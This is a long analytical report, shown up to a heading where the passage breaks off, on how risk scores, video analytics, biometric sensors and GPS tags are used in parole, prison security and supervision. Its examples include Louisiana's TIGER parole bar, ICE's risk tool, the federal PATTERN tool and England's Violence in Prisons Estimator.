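When ProPublica reported on the law, about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prison population, had moderate or high risk ratings, though some were ineligible for parole for other reasons. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state used risk scores to automatically bar large parts of its prison population from parole.

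### Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

Two months before Calvin Alexander's parole hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote to say that he was no longer eligible because the risk-scoring system TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Alexander was 70 and nearly blind, used a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had a clean disciplinary record, and in prison he had trained for a trade, joined a drug treatment programme and attended anger management classes. His daughter had prepared a room for him in New Orleans.

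An old parole violation was an important part of Alexander's score. He had drunk alcohol and stayed out after curfew while on parole for a 1994 drug possession conviction. The factors ProPublica lists don't include his current age or his health, whereas the English formula weights age heavily. Alexander can't read, so another prisoner took down his answers to ProPublica's questions. He said that learning he could do nothing to lower his score was "like walking into a brick wall".

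Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar criminal history, but his hearing was in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and he had broken parole twice before. Staff had also written him up for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. His warden told the board that Allen had kept taking classes after he could no longer earn time off for them. One board member asked Allen whether the score might be wrong, and Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, was working full time as a truck driver and had not broken his parole conditions.

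Allen's success is consistent with his rating, because many people rated a moderate risk never reoffend. But a hearing can add evidence that the score leaves out, such as what the warden had learned from watching Allen for years. Alexander may have had equally good evidence, but the board never heard it.

### The case for the bar, and the results so far

Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, argued that it would make the system more efficient because unrealistic petitions were keeping the board from giving priority to the people who most deserved release. But the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023, according to ProPublica. Landry cited safety and respect for victims. He said that early release sent unreformed criminals back to their neighbourhoods and that they repeatedly returned to prison.

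A better argument for a fixed rule is consistency. Under the old system, a person with a moderate rating could win or lose depending on whether Marabella or a stricter member sat on the panel. A man at San Quentin prison in California described a similar problem to the prison's newspaper. A board had told his friend to complete a programme, but when the friend returned 18 months later having completed it, a new panel set new requirements. Louisiana's rule, however, brings consistency only to the people it refuses. The outcome for people with a low rating still depends on which members hear the case, and a single member can now block release.

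Tyrone Charles was one of those who got a hearing. He had spent three decades in prison for an armed robbery he committed at 20. In July 2025, two members of his panel voted for release. The third, Steve Prator, had been the police chief whose detectives investigated the robbery, according to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026). Prator voted against release, and Charles stayed in prison.

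Louisiana paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023 and six a month in the first months after the law took effect. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows a partial recovery. The board granted parole to 71 of 343 people in 2024 and to 114 of 391 in 2025, when it averaged between nine and ten grants a month.

The risk score accounts for only part of the fall in paroles. Verite News counted 858 paroles from 1,785 hearings in the two years before Landry took office, and 185 paroles from 714 hearings in the two years after. (The board's figures add up to 734 hearings.) If the new board had granted parole as often as the old one, 714 hearings would have led to about 340 releases. There were roughly 155 fewer because members voted against parole more often or because one vote now counted for more. The stricter disciplinary rule explains some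 of the drop in hearings. The board also says that a 2017 reform had already released many of the easier cases, and that people convicted of violent crimes now make up more than 55 percent of the prison population, up from about 43 percent in 2012.

The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score between August and mid-December 2024, which is the only direct count of the score's effect. If the board had granted parole at its earlier rate, about 34 of those people would have been released. That rate is probably too high for people with moderate or high ratings, but the count of 70 also leaves out everyone who never got a hearing date.

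The board defends its work by pointing out that about 23 percent of the people it paroled returned to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that rate among everyone released. This comparison would make any parole board look good, since boards try to pick people who will do well. The people counted also left prison before the new law, when the board could still overrule a moderate rating, so the figures, if they show anything, support the discretion that the law took away.

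Louisiana will still release many of the people whom the score bars from parole, under supervision, once they have earned enough time off for good behaviour. For them the law only delays release, so any safety gain has to come from the extra months or years they spend in prison. In 2025 the board began reviewing their risk and needs to decide whether they should have special conditions after release, which is much closer to what TIGER's creators say they built it for.

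Holding one person in a Louisiana state prison for another five years costs roughly $174,000 more than supervising them on parole, because a prison place costs about $37,000 a year and parole supervision about $2,200. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a forecast that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion in new prisons. The population grew only from 28,093 to 30,161 in the two years to December 2025, according to the Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Briefing Book* (2026), but this is a weak test of the forecast because most people sentenced under the new rules would not have been due for parole yet.

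### What goes wrong when a tool changes purpose

A score can be equally accurate in two uses and still suit only one of them. Suppose that sending someone on a drug course he doesn't need does 1 unit of harm, and failing to treat someone who needs it does 9. The formula gives a threshold of 10 percent, so it makes sense to put a man with a 15 percent risk in the moderate band and offer him the course. Now suppose a parole board uses the same band, though holding him unnecessarily for years might do 30 units of harm and wrongly releasing him 45. The threshold should then be 40 percent, and the board should release him. If it keeps the old band, it will hold him based on a threshold set for assigning courses.

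These figures for the harm of each error are invented, and Louisiana's corrections department didn't answer ProPublica's questions about how it uses TIGER. But any parole system that borrows its risk bands from treatment programmes faces the same danger. It also adopts their low threshold, which suits treatment because a false positive there does little harm, but which in parole can keep someone in prison unnecessarily.

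The factors are also better suited to assigning programs than to deciding parole. Old convictions and a poor work history are good reasons to offer someone job training. But a parole hearing is supposed to find out whether the person has changed since then, and a score made mostly of fixed facts can reflect little of that change. In Louisiana, a moderate rating may get someone into treatment and then, after he completes it, keep him from telling the parole board about it.

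Using a risk score to decide parole, rather than to direct help, can also make its data less accurate. Someone who expects help may admit to a drug problem, but he has good reason to hide it if admitting it could hurt his chances of parole. People who can't improve those chances also have less reason to behave well or take classes. Alexander said that others in prison had lost hope and turned to drugs and violence. His account alone can't establish a trend, but the state could check by comparing disciplinary records from before and after August 2024.

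TIGER also predicts whether someone will return to prison, which is a different question from how much harm he would do. Nordyke and his colleague Ed Shihadeh found in the data that no one released after a second-degree murder conviction had come back. Nordyke concluded that a murderer made a safer neighbour than a drug user or a drunk driver. That may be right about the chance of return, but a parole bar based on that chance will tend to keep people with addictions and a string of drug convictions, like Alexander, in prison in the name of preventing violent crime.

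### The constitutional argument

The US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, including laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that Louisiana's rule appears to do this, since people have traditionally treated the chance of parole as part of the sentence.

Courts have been readier to strike down longer sentences than stricter parole rules. In *California Department of Corrections v. Morales* (1995), the US Supreme Court allowed California to hold parole hearings less often for some prisoners because the change created only a speculative risk of longer imprisonment. Louisiana's rule is harsher because it cancels the hearing altogether. In *Paul Massey v. Louisiana Department of Public Safety & Corrections* (2014), the state's supreme court held that Louisiana could not retroactively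 take away a man's eligibility for good-behaviour credits. The federal appeals court that covers Louisiana has also held that a retroactive change to parole voting in Texas may be unconstitutional, according to Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation*.

The state could reply that good-behaviour credits follow fixed rules but parole was always up to the board, so nobody can prove that a particular person would have been paroled. That is a reasonable point about one person, but it is much weaker for a group in which nearly half used to get parole. No court appears to have ruled on the TIGER requirement.

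### Changing the recommendation without changing the score

In US immigration detention, ICE has used the Risk Classification Assessment since about 2013. The tool uses answers about criminal history, family ties and similar facts to score a person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. It used to recommend either detention or release, but in 2018 Mica Rosenberg and Reade Levinson reported for Reuters that ICE had removed the "release" recommendation in 2017. An ICE spokesman confirmed the change and said that officers could still override the tool.

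Removing that option is equivalent to setting the threshold at zero, which makes sense only if wrongly detaining someone does no harm. The risk scores could be as accurate as before, and a validation study would find nothing wrong with them. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which sued over detention in the New York area, said that, according to ICE's own data, the agency's office there released about 47 percent of people classified as low-risk before June 2017 and about 3 percent afterwards. Officers could override the software's recommendation, but evidently they seldom did. Detention policy changed at about the same time as the software, so the policy may have mattered more. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the office to consider each person's case individually.

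In July 2025, ICE tightened its policy further by telling officers to treat most people who had entered the country unlawfully as ineligible for bond, so the risk score has little effect in their cases.

### A score that people can lower

The federal prison system also links release to a risk score, but its rules meet some of the objections to Louisiana's law. Under the First Step Act of 2018, people in federal prison can earn time credits by taking part in approved programmes and work, unless their offence excludes them. The Bureau of Prisons rates their risk with PATTERN, a tool that predicts new arrests and returns to custody within three years of release. People rated minimum or low risk can use their credits to move to home confinement or a halfway house early, or to start supervised release up to a year early.

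PATTERN counts completed programmes, drug treatment and recent misconduct as well as age and criminal history, and staff recalculate the score regularly. Someone in a higher risk band can also ask the warden for approval, which depends partly on showing a real effort to lower the risk. This gives people a reason to complete programmes, but age and criminal history limit how far some of them can lower their scores.

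The risk tool PATTERN has had serious faults. NPR reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 people had been put in the wrong risk category, according to the Justice Department. The tool also overestimated general reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian people, and underestimated violent reoffending for some people of colour.

The federal Bureau of Prisons has already used its risk score for a new purpose once. When COVID-19 reached the prisons in March 2020, Attorney General William Barr told the bureau to prioritize people in the minimum-risk band for home confinement. The bureau had to choose quickly and already had the scores. But the score was designed to predict reoffending in the three years after release, not whether someone could stay safely at home under supervision during an epidemic.

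### Release by date

England and Wales avoid individual predictions for most prisoners by fixing the release point in law. Since 1 October 2026, eligible people have left after a third of their sentence instead of 40 or 50 percent. Xinhua's *Early release of prisoners begins in England, Wales under new scheme* (2026) reports an estimate of about 700 releases on the first day and 4,500 in total by June 2027. Neilson's *Early release and the progression model*, written for the penal reform charity the Howard League, explains that the government had narrowed the scheme over the summer and delayed it by a month.

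AI plays some part in the UK's early prisoner release scheme, according to The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026). Its role is probably administrative, since the release point depends on the sentence and the statute. After prisons freed several people by mistake in 2025, the prisons minister, James Timpson, said that Wandsworth prison could use AI to help staff with release paperwork. Calculating a release date is a much safer use of software than predicting a crime, because the calculation has a right answer and a person can check it before the prisoner leaves. A mistake could still do serious harm, for example by keeping someone in prison a month too long.

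### People denied parole despite low scores

Parole boards can also refuse people with low risk scores. A 2023 report by the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform organisation, examined 168 transcripts of parole hearings in New York. Most of the people denied parole had low scores on COMPAS, according to *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* (Johnson, 2025), an article in San Quentin's prison newspaper. This finding is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all applicants had low scores. If most did, most of those refused would too, even if the board followed the scores closely.

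In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (2022), Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus used machine learning to estimate the risk of people who came before New York's parole board. They concluded that the board could have released about twice as many people without raising the rate of new arrests. That estimate depends on predicting how people would have behaved if the board had released them, which is always uncertain.

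A parole board may deny release to a low-risk person for reasons other than predicted risk. New York law lets the board refuse someone if release would make the crime seem less serious. A board that does so is punishing, and a better risk score wouldn't change its decision. It should at least state its reason openly, and Johnson notes that New York requires the board to explain in writing any denial that departs from the COMPAS score.

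Researchers in California want to use software to check the parole board's decisions instead of scoring prisoners. Catalin Voss, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and his colleagues planned a tool that would read hearing transcripts, learn how the board usually decides and flag denials that seem inconsistent for another review. They asked the prison system for data on race so that they could check for bias, and sued when it refused. A tool like this could repeat the board's habits if people treated its output as correct. But if it flagged a denial wrongly, the worst result would be a second review that changes nothing.

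### When officials follow scores and when they override them

People commonly fear that officials will either obey risk scores blindly or ignore them, and field studies find that officials often ignore them. In 2011, Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but led to only a small increase in releases before trial. Both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

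A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is stronger evidence on the same point. Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly selected the cases in which a judge would receive a pretrial risk score. They reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The trial covered very few decision makers, so it can't show how a parole board would react.

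Parole boards may take more notice of risk scores. Richard Berk studied the introduction of machine learning forecasts at Pennsylvania's board in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions and Recidivism* (2017). The board released about the same share of people as before, so people in prison lost nothing overall. But it chose different people to release, and rearrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes appear to have fallen. The study was a comparison over time rather than a randomised trial, but it is still the best evidence that a score can help when a board treats it as advice.

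Judges override recommendations based on risk scores more often for some groups than for others. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default of release for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia, who see a risk score at sentencing, were often more lenient with young people than the score-based recommendation. Such an override can be reasonable, because youth raises the risk of reoffending but many judges also think it makes a person less to blame.

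The same score can also affect different people in opposite ways. For *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges a description of a fictional defendant, with or without a risk assessment. They reported that the assessment made judges less likely to imprison a fairly well-off defendant and more likely to imprison a poor one. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), an experiment with members of the public recruited online, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that seeing the scores raised participants' estimates of risk for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. Participants also predicted less accurately than the score alone, even though they could have copied it.

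Thomas Cohen and colleagues found in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016) that probation officers changed a federal risk tool's rating in about one case in ten, nearly always to a higher risk level. The people whose ratings they raised reoffended at rates closer to the original prediction, so on average the officers had made the ratings less accurate.

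Officers have an understandable reason to raise risk ratings. If someone with a low rating commits a serious crime, an investigator will ask why nobody raised it, but nobody investigates a rating that was too high. Officials therefore face almost no personal consequences for a wrongful detention, which lowers the threshold in the formula regardless of policy. An agency could counter this by recording every override with its reason and comparing how people fared afterwards, including those whose risk an officer had lowered. Louisiana can no longer do that for people with moderate ratings, because the board has no power to parole them.

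## Predicting and detecting violence inside prisons

Prison staff also use risk scores to help decide which prison someone goes to, how closely to watch him and what help to offer. These scores predict assaults in custody rather than offences after release, so the staff who act on a score also write the incident reports that go into the next one.

### The Violence in Prisons Estimator

Prison staff in England and Wales use the Violence in Prisons Estimator to identify who is likely to be violent over the next year. His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), which runs the prison system there, published a description of the tool, *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, in April 2025. According to the description, the tool uses eight facts about each person. These are the person's age and seven facts about time in custody and assaults there, such as the number of assaults and the days since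 the last one. The tool does not use the original offence or require an interview.

The result is an expected number of violent incidents. An estimate of 2 means that people of a similar age and history were involved in an average of two incidents each in the following year. Very different patterns can produce the same average. An estimate of 0.5 would fit a group in which half the people had one incident each and the rest had none, or one in which one person in 20 had ten and the rest had none.

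The tool is an Explainable Boosting Machine, the method that Ministry of Justice researchers also preferred for predicting serious violence in the community. Analysts trained the tool on about 45,000 records. Staff see how much age and past violence each contribute to the estimate, so an officer can tell whether a 19-year-old man scores high because of his past violence or mostly because of his age.

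About 2,000 people a month use the application that contains the estimates, though some of them are looking for other information. The estimates also go into the software that recommends a security category for each prisoner. In the year to November 2024, staff used that software for about 50,000 first decisions and 83,000 reviews. HMPPS says that a person makes every decision and never relies on the estimate alone. That rule is sensible, but the estimate can still change the outcome of a close case, even though it is only one of ten considerations.

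HMPPS reports that the tool "significantly outperforms" a simple assault rate at predicting violence in a test on 2019 data. It gives no AUC, calibration results or error rates. An assault rate is also easy to outperform, since a man who has one fight in his first two weeks has a rate of 26 a year.

HMPPS suggests using the tool to assess new arrivals, but someone who has never been in custody has no record there, so his estimate can be little more than the average for his age. The analysts also trained the tool only on people who spent at least 95 percent of the year in custody, which leaves out many people on short sentences. The application displays a warning to staff that estimates are less reliable for people new to custody and for people with serious assaults on their record. The warning about serious assaults is presumably there because the tool counts assaults without weighing their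 severity, so a shove and a stabbing each count as one.

HMPPS says that prisons record violent incidents "with a high level of quality". *Lammy five years on* (2023), a report by the British charity Prison Reform Trust, says that prisons record information inconsistently. Shipley argues in *Can AI prevent prison violence?* that data from prison staff are often very poor. Both discuss prison data in general, so they don't show that the assault records are poor, but HMPPS has published no check that supports its claim.

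### Michigan's security levels

Michigan's prisons have four general security levels, I, II, IV and V, with segregation above them. The level affects how freely people can move, how closely staff supervise them and what they can do each day. WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, which reprints the corrections department's announcement, says people at lower levels may have more access to job training and higher education. Violence prevention courses are available at all four levels.

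On 1 December 2026 the department began testing a new way of setting these levels in some of its men's prisons. It developed the system with Recidiviz, a technology nonprofit that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states. The department now collects the data for its reviews on a schedule, but the new system will analyse information as it comes in. The department expects the system to predict future violence about 30 percent more accurately. It will look at the results before deciding whether to use the system more widely.

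Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) describes the goal as a 30 percent reduction in the risk of violence, a much bigger claim than the department made. Better prediction reduces violence only if someone acts on it and the action works.

Even the smaller claim is hard to interpret. Suppose the old system had an AUC of 0.60. If the new AUC is 30 percent higher, it is 0.78, a very large improvement. But if the new system is 30 percent further above guessing, which has an AUC of 0.50, its AUC is only 0.63, and staff might never notice the difference. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) points out that the department didn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at the figure. Nor did the department explain there what information the system uses, whether staff can override it, how the department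 will check for bias or what part AI plays.

Other states have been more open than Michigan about testing. The New Mexico Corrections Department's *CD 081200* (2025), the state's classification policy, cites a 2023 validation study by researchers at the University of New Mexico. Michigan could do a similar study at little cost by calculating the new scores in prisons outside the pilot, without showing them to staff, and then checking whether the old or the new system better predicted violence.

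Constant updating could help people whose records are out of date. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, a Michigan advocacy group, told Daily Press about a young man who missed parole because the department listed him as a gang member. A review found that he had not been involved with the gang for years. The department removed the label, and he joined a programme and was released. A system that detected years without gang activity might have prompted that review sooner, but it could just as quickly raise someone's level after one disputed incident.

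### How a score can produce its own evidence

A high score can lead staff to watch a man more closely or move him to a more secure wing. They then see and record more of what he does. The extra attention may also change how he behaves. At the end of the year, the software counts the new records and calculates another score, which may be high mainly because of how staff responded to the first one.

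Suppose Adam and Ben are the same age and each gets into four violent incidents a year. In the first year, staff watch them equally and happen to record three of Adam's incidents and one of Ben's. Adam therefore gets a higher score, and staff start to watch him closely. From then on, they record 75 percent of his incidents and 25 percent of Ben's. The table shows what staff record in the second year, depending on how Adam responds.

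| | Incidents that happen | Share recorded | Incidents on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 4 | 25% | 1 |
| Adam, if his behaviour stays the same | 4 | 75% | 3 |
| Adam, if close watching prevents one incident | 3 | 75% | 2.25 |
| Adam, if a move to a rougher wing causes one more | 5 | 75% | 3.75 |

Adam looks more dangerous than Ben in all three cases, even the one in which he is less violent. His actual violence would have to fall by more than two-thirds before his record looked better than Ben's. As with uneven policing, a validation study wouldn't detect the error. In the first case, for example, last year's records predict this year's perfectly, although the two men behave alike.

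The effect is probably much smaller for stabbings, which staff usually learn about anyway, but the Estimator also counts shoves and scuffles.

Recorded violence also varies by place. Keenan-Kurgan (2026), in *Advocates*, reports that prisons in Michigan's Upper Peninsula hold about a quarter of the state's prisoners but record nearly three-quarters of assaults on staff. Recorded assaults on staff are therefore roughly eight or nine times as common per prisoner there as in the rest of the state. Some of this gap may come from which prisoners the department sends north, and some from severe staff shortages there. In a score built from incident records, the whole gap would appear as a difference between individual prisoners.

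Research is mixed on how strongly this happens. *Safety in prison* (McGuire, 2026), a review for the Ministry of Justice of research up to March 2023, describes an American study in which people who took college courses in prison were more likely to get a major disciplinary report. The researchers suggested a "surveillance effect", since someone enrolled in a course can get into trouble for missing a session. Those reports weren't necessarily about violence, but they show how being under more rules can add to a person's record.

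A California study of more than 60,000 people found no detectable effect of security level on serious rule violation reports, which include violence and threats. If closer supervision greatly increased the number of reports, the study should have detected that. But the study suggests that officers may overlook some violations to keep the peace. Stricter supervision could also prevent some violence while exposing more of the rest. Michigan and HMPPS would need to test their own systems.

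HMPPS's published checks probably wouldn't detect the problem. One checks that two people of similar age with a similar history of violence get similar estimates. Adam's and Ben's estimates would pass because their recorded histories differ. HMPPS lists the main risks as misuse of the tool, changes in the data and changes in how well the data predict violence. It doesn't list the possibility that staff responses to the estimates create some of the data.

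Unequal treatment by staff could enter the scores in the same way. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Racial divisions in prisons* found that Black men were more likely than other men to report that staff had restrained and segregated them, and prison data also showed more use of force against them. This is a good reason to check whether staff over-record assaults by Black prisoners, though it doesn't prove that they do. HMPPS says it evaluated the Estimator thoroughly for bias but, as the Prison Reform Trust (2025) told a parliamentary committee, HMPPS has not published the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

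The Prison Reform Trust also says that Black, Asian and minority ethnic men and Muslim men make up an even larger share of the higher security categories than of the prison population. The prison service's assessment found that the categorisation software didn't appear to have caused this, but hadn't reduced it either. The trust suspects that earlier intelligence reports, which prisoners can't effectively challenge, are part of the cause.

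A prison could directly measure whether staff record incidents at different rates for people with high and low risk scores. Staff from another prison could watch the same number of randomly chosen hours of footage for each group and count the unrecorded incidents. Medical records of injuries would be another check, because a broken jaw needs treatment even if no officer saw the assault.

### Cameras that look for fights

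Ordinary prison cameras mostly help after an incident, because nobody can watch hundreds of screens at once. Video analytics software examines the footage as it arrives. It typically tracks the outlines or joints of the people in view, compares their movements with examples of fights, falls or climbing, and alerts the control room if it finds a match.

Hong Kong's prison service announced in 2019 that it was testing cameras that detect abnormal behaviour such as self-harm, and Singapore's uses video analytics to detect fights. Also in 2019, the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia in Germany commissioned software to recognise preparations for suicide in footage from cell cameras. ABC News' *Texas county explores AI-powered cameras to monitor jail inmates, improve emergency response* (2026) describes a county in the United States that is still considering such cameras.

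Detection and false-alarm rates measured in working prisons are hard to find, but laboratory results give some idea of what to expect. Ming Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 five-second clips from surveillance cameras for *RWF-2000* (2020), half of them violent, and built a model that classified about 87 percent correctly. Newer models do better, but nearly all prison footage is peaceful, so the false-alarm rate matters most.

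A prison with 200 cameras produces about 3.5 million five-second clips a day. If the software wrongly flagged one peaceful clip in a thousand, the control room would get nearly 3,500 false alarms a day, or more than two a minute. To keep false alarms to ten a day, the software could wrongly flag only about one clip in 350,000. Suppliers can reduce false alarms by having the software wait until several clips in a row look like a fight, but this delays the alarm.

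False camera alarms are easier to check than false flags on phone calls, because an officer can look at the screen and see in seconds whether anything is happening. They become dangerous when staff respond before looking. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *REJECT BRIEFCAM AI SURVEILLANCE IN COOK COUNTY JAIL* (2026) warns of this as part of a campaign against the proposed purchase of BriefCam, a video analytics program, for Chicago's main jail. Officers who run into a housing unit expecting a fight can start one. The group gives no measured error rate for BriefCam, but the county board could ask the supplier for one before buying the software.

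The evidence that cameras reduce violence in prisons is limited. McGuire found only a few studies of CCTV and body-worn cameras there. Staff reported feeling differently about their safety, but the number of reported incidents didn't measurably change. Cameras may still have reduced violence, since the number of reports could stay the same if cameras prevented some assaults and detected others that staff would have missed.

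Facial recognition identifies the people in an image by comparing faces, much as voice matching compares voices. A prison has good photographs of everyone it holds, so its own population is fairly easy to identify, but error rates can still vary a lot between groups. Patrick Grother and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST found in 2019 that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others, with high rates for African and East Asian faces. The best algorithms had much smaller gaps. The Coalition says that 68 percent of the people in Cook County Jail are Black, so the county should find out how large the gaps are in the algorithm it is buying.

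Three English prisons tested facial recognition and other identity checks on visitors in 2018 and 2019 to catch people smuggling drugs. The Ministry of Justice reported that at one of them, more visitors than usual failed to turn up after learning about the software. The ministry took this as a sign that smugglers had stayed away. Some probably had, but the no-shows could also have included visitors who weren't smuggling anything and didn't want the prison to scan their faces.

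### Sensors for people in medical danger

A wristband can measure a person's pulse, and a radar unit on a cell wall can detect the chest movements of breathing. Either can send an alarm if the signal stops. In 2023, Fulton County in Georgia agreed to pay about $2 million for wristbands that track heart rate and location in its jail, where several people had died. *U.S. jails expand continuous biometric monitoring as data rules lag* (Kimery, 2026) reports that wearable sensors and AI camera analysis are spreading in American correctional facilities, while rules on consent, storage and later use of the data remain inconsistent.

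The best measured rates of detection and false alarms come from a consumer smartwatch that calls for help when its wearer's pulse stops. Kamal Shah and colleagues at Google tested it in *Automated loss of pulse detection on a consumer smartwatch* (2025). They simulated cardiac arrest in volunteers by cutting off blood flow to the arm. The watch detected about 67 percent of these events, and in normal use it made one mistaken emergency call about every 22 years of wear.

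At that rate, a jail of 1,000 people would have about 46 false alarms a year, slightly less than one a week, and staff could easily check every one. The watch would probably work less well in a jail than it did with the volunteers, because some people would damage the bands or wear them loosely, and because it prompts the wearer to respond before it calls anyone. Even so, because a pulse is much easier to define than a threat, these figures are far more encouraging than those for detecting fights or planned crimes.

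A sensor can also raise an alarm sooner than routine checks by staff. Illinois requires jail staff to check in person on everyone in custody every 30 minutes, and an audit cited by the Coalition found that Cook County missed that standard nearly 20 percent of the time. Someone who hangs himself can die within minutes, so half-hourly checks will often come too late even if staff never miss one.

The Coalition argues that technology must not replace these checks. It is right, because a watch that misses a third of cardiac arrests is a poor substitute for a person at the door. But the Coalition's own figures also support using both. It is sensible to add the sensor, keep the checks and report separately how often staff carry them out.

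### Whether a flag brings help

The best argument for all these systems is that the people they watch are also the people most often hurt. In 2025 Michigan recorded 527 assaults on prisoners and 355 on prison staff, according to CBS News (2026). There are far fewer staff, so each was more likely to be the victim of a recorded assault, but prisoners have more reason not to report an attack. Prisons in England and Wales had more than 30,000 assaults in the year to March 2025, up 9 percent, and about two-thirds were between prisoners. Suicide was the leading single cause of death in US local jails in 2019, accounting for about 30 percent of deaths, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics.

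A person in custody can't move house or avoid a dangerous neighbour. A prison that takes away people's ability to protect themselves owes them protection, and a tool that gives officers ten minutes' warning of an attack could be worth a considerable loss of privacy. Many prisoners would probably agree. Whether the tool protects them depends on how staff respond to its warnings.

HMPPS describes the Estimator mainly as a way to find people who might benefit from support, and says staff use it to choose people for wellbeing sessions. Three months later, the Ministry of Justice's *AI to stop prison violence before it happens* (2025) described the same sort of prediction as a way to identify "dangerous prisoners and bring them under tight supervision", or to move them before violence escalates. Both could be true, since one prison may use a high estimate to arrange counselling and another to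 arrange a transfer. Counting how often each happens would be easy, and would show how prisons use the estimates much better than either description does.

Judging by their usual procedures, prisons pay more attention to likely attackers than to likely victims. According to the prisons inspectorate's *Glossary 2026*, every adult prison in England and Wales uses "challenge, support and intervention plans" for people who are violent or at heightened risk of violence, but only some also use them to support victims. HMPPS likewise tested the Estimator on how well it identifies people who commit violence. An Australian study in McGuire's review found that age, earlier victimisation and earlier misconduct all helped to predict who would be assaulted, so a prison could use much the same data to decide who needs a safer cell.

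In Michigan, a higher security level is a restriction, even though the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Michigan Administrative Code* says that classification is "not a punitive or disciplinary sanction". The restriction may protect other people. Byron Osborn, president of the officers' union, told News From The States that most assaults wouldn't happen if the department held violent men at the right level, in single cells at Level V. Single cells would at least prevent assaults on cellmates. If the new system identifies these men more accurately, it could also benefit others by letting them move down a level.

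The California study found no detectable difference in serious violations between security levels, and McGuire's review found little evidence that segregation reduces violence. Several studies in the review linked treatment programmes to less violence, but the results for education and job training were mixed. Crampton complains that people at higher security levels get fewer programmes, so those with the worst scores may have less access to the programmes most likely to help them.

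Scoring each person may also draw attention away from causes that no individual controls. In one study in McGuire's review, the circumstances of an incident predicted violence better than the characteristics of prisoners or staff. Another study followed 114 US federal prison sites over eight years and found more violence in months when managers answered complaints late or rejected more of them, and in the months that followed. That study can't prove that slow answers cause violence, but a prison that already logs its complaints could act on the finding immediately, without scoring anyone.

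Suicide alerts should also be judged by how staff respond to them. In many American jails, staff take away the person's clothes and belongings and put him in a bare cell under constant watch. This can keep someone alive in the short term, but it feels much like punishment, and someone who has been through it has good reason to hide how he feels the next time. Similarly, if staff punish people for taking off a wristband meant to detect medical emergencies, or use a raised heart rate as evidence of a fight, people would have a reason to avoid wearing it, including those at highest risk of cardiac arrest.

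## Tags, phone check-ins and location matching under supervision

Ankle tags and phone apps are the main tools for monitoring people under supervision. Because these people live at home, the tools have to work in basement flats, moving cars and places with poor phone reception. Both can send alerts about people who have done nothing wrong, and an alert can lead to a return to custody.

### How a GPS tag works and fails

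A GPS tag works out its position from satellite signals and sends it over a mobile phone network to a monitoring company. Software checks the position against the wearer's conditions, such as a night curfew or an exclusion zone (an area the wearer must not enter).

A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that tags are accurate to about 10 metres, and a little less accurate indoors, according to openparliament.ca. That is good enough for most purposes, but a tag that records its position once a minute takes 1,440 readings a day. If just one reading in 1,000 is badly wrong, the wearer will seem to be in the wrong place more than once a day on average.

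Software can wait for a second bad reading before it sends an alert, but this helps less than it should because errors tend to repeat while the wearer stays in the same spot. One man in England said his tag had placed him two miles away at 2, 3, 4 and 5 a.m., when cameras showed that he hadn't left his building. He was one of five people on probation whom Yates, McAlonan and Omoruyi (2025) interviewed for *Process Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project*.

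Small location errors matter most at the edge of an exclusion zone. A man walking on the permitted side of a boundary road may appear to be on the other side. The monitoring company can ignore readings from the first 20 metres inside the boundary, but then the person the zone protects gets a later warning.

A tag can also lose its signal when a vehicle roof blocks it, a court official told the Albuquerque Journal. In Massachusetts, one kind of tag sends an alert after 10 minutes of movement in an hour without a satellite signal, according to *Global Positioning System Monitoring Alerts*, an appendix to a state audit. A long van ride or wrapping the tag in foil could trigger that alert, and the monitoring company sees the same thing in both cases.

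A tag with a flat battery reports no location, so supervisors reasonably treat charging as a condition of release. But some of the people Yates and colleagues interviewed didn't know how long to charge the tag or what its vibrations meant, and there was a fear that a broken charger would lead to prison. Probation staff confirmed that people had gone back to prison for failing to charge their tags.

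### From an alert to a cell

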